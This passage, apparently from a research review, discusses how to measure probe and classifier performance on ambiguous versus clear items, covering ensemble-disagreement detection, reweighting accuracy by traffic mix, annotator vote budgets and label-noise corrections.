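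In *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency*, Singh, Keane and Pakrashi (2026) propose an automatic way to find ambiguous items. They train 25 classifiers on random resamples of the same data, then have each one label every test item and 99 slight variations of it. An item counts as ambiguous if the classifiers disagree with one another or if individual classifiers keep changing their answers between variations. If the classifiers agree but all change their answers at about the same point, the item probably lies on a boundary they share. If each classifier's answers are stable but the classifiers disagree, more training data might resolve the disagreement.

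The tests used decision trees, mainly on tables of numbers. Average accuracy was 91% on the stable items and close to chance on the ambiguous ones. Among wines that people had scored from 3 to 9, the ambiguous ones mostly had middle scores. However, the method was not significantly better at choosing which items to leave unanswered than counting the 25 classifiers' votes on the original item, and on the wine data it did worse.

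The method needs 2,500 predictions per item. For a linear probe, these take little compute if the variations are small changes to a saved activation, because each prediction is one dot product. If the variations are rewrites of the text, the language model has to run another 99 times per item. Singh and colleagues leave the extension to deep networks for future work.

The 25 classifiers can also all make the same mistake. If the training data contains no harmless questions about malware, all 25 may classify such a question as harmful with high confidence. Their disagreement is therefore a decent way to choose items for human annotators, alongside a random sample, but it can't replace the annotators.

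### Restating the result for real use

Separate scores for clear and borderline items make it possible to estimate a probe's performance for a particular use. Suppose a probe has 95% accuracy on clear items and 70% on borderline ones, and 60% of the traffic is borderline. Its expected accuracy is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%. If only 10% of the traffic were borderline, its expected accuracy would be 92.5%.

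The share of borderline traffic has to be measured on real inputs. Labeling 400 randomly chosen conversations would give 60% with a margin of about ±5 points, which changes the estimated overall accuracy by only about 1 point. Measuring the 70% accuracy on 200 borderline items would give a margin of about ±6 points, which changes the estimate by almost 4. The budget is therefore better spent on extra borderline test items than on a more exact traffic count.

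This calculation works for accuracy and the Brier score because both are averages over items. For a monitor, the researcher should reweight the true-positive and false-positive rates separately. For AUROC, the researcher should recalculate the score with a weight on each item, because AUROC also compares clear positives with borderline negatives. These estimates assume that the borderline test items resemble the borderline traffic, which is another reason not to write all the test items by hand.

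In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) tested individual neurons in a small code model on generated Python prompts. Wilam drew prompt features such as length and nesting at the rates found in real code and recorded every draw, so the results can be reweighted to estimate the outcome for another mix of prompts without running the model again. Changing the mix typically moved the neurons' readings 2.34 times as far as drawing new prompts from the same mix did.

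### Cost, noise and misleadingly hard tests

Borderline items cost more to label because they need more annotators, and researchers disagree about how to spend a fixed budget. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that up to 100 ratings per item could make comparisons between two models more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of ratings per item rises when the calculation accounts for each annotator's habits across items. On one dataset, it rose from 40 to 100. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating on each of many items gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many.

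The right number of votes per item depends on what the researcher wants to know. One vote per item is enough to find out which of two probes has the better Brier score, if there are many items. Disagreement between annotators adds the same expected amount to both scores, so it cancels in the comparison. Sorting items into bands of agreement needs many more votes. Kohli's training experiments show a similar difference. Three annotators per item gave 81% of the possible improvement in matching the human vote shares, but only 51% of the improvement in identifying disputed items. With 20 annotators, the figures were 94% and 89%.

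A cheaper plan is to collect three votes on every item and about 20 more on the disputed ones. Some unanimous items need extra votes too, since three people will all agree on a 60/40 item 28% of the time. Random variation in the votes also inflates the Brier score against soft labels. Subtracting s(1 − s)/(n − 1) from each item's score corrects for this on average, where n is the number of annotators and s is the observed share of votes for the label.

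Better instructions can remove some of the noise. Two oncologists who rated 200 patient questions for *CG-Probes* disagreed about how sensitive the topic was in 101 of them. An unclear rule about urgent physical symptoms caused 100 of those disagreements, and clarifying it resolved them. In HateXplain, by contrast, 73% of the annotator pairs that split between "hateful" and "offensive" had highlighted substantially overlapping words. These annotators had apparently noticed the same things but set different thresholds, so carelessness is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

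A hard test can mislead as much as an easy one. In the traffic example, the expected accuracy is 80%, but a test of only borderline items would give 70% and a test of only clear items would give 95%. The problem is worse if the researcher picks items because the probe gets them wrong. A hard set is useful for comparing probes or finding a weakness, but its score should be reported alongside the clear-item score and the estimated mix of clear and borderline items.

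Some studies can reasonably skip borderline items, such as those testing only whether a model's activations contain any information about anger. Clear examples are the most efficient way to test this, and a probe that beats the text-only classifier on new clear examples is good evidence that the information is there. The researcher can then report that the probe distinguishes fury from mild irritation, and leave its accuracy on cases in between for a later test.
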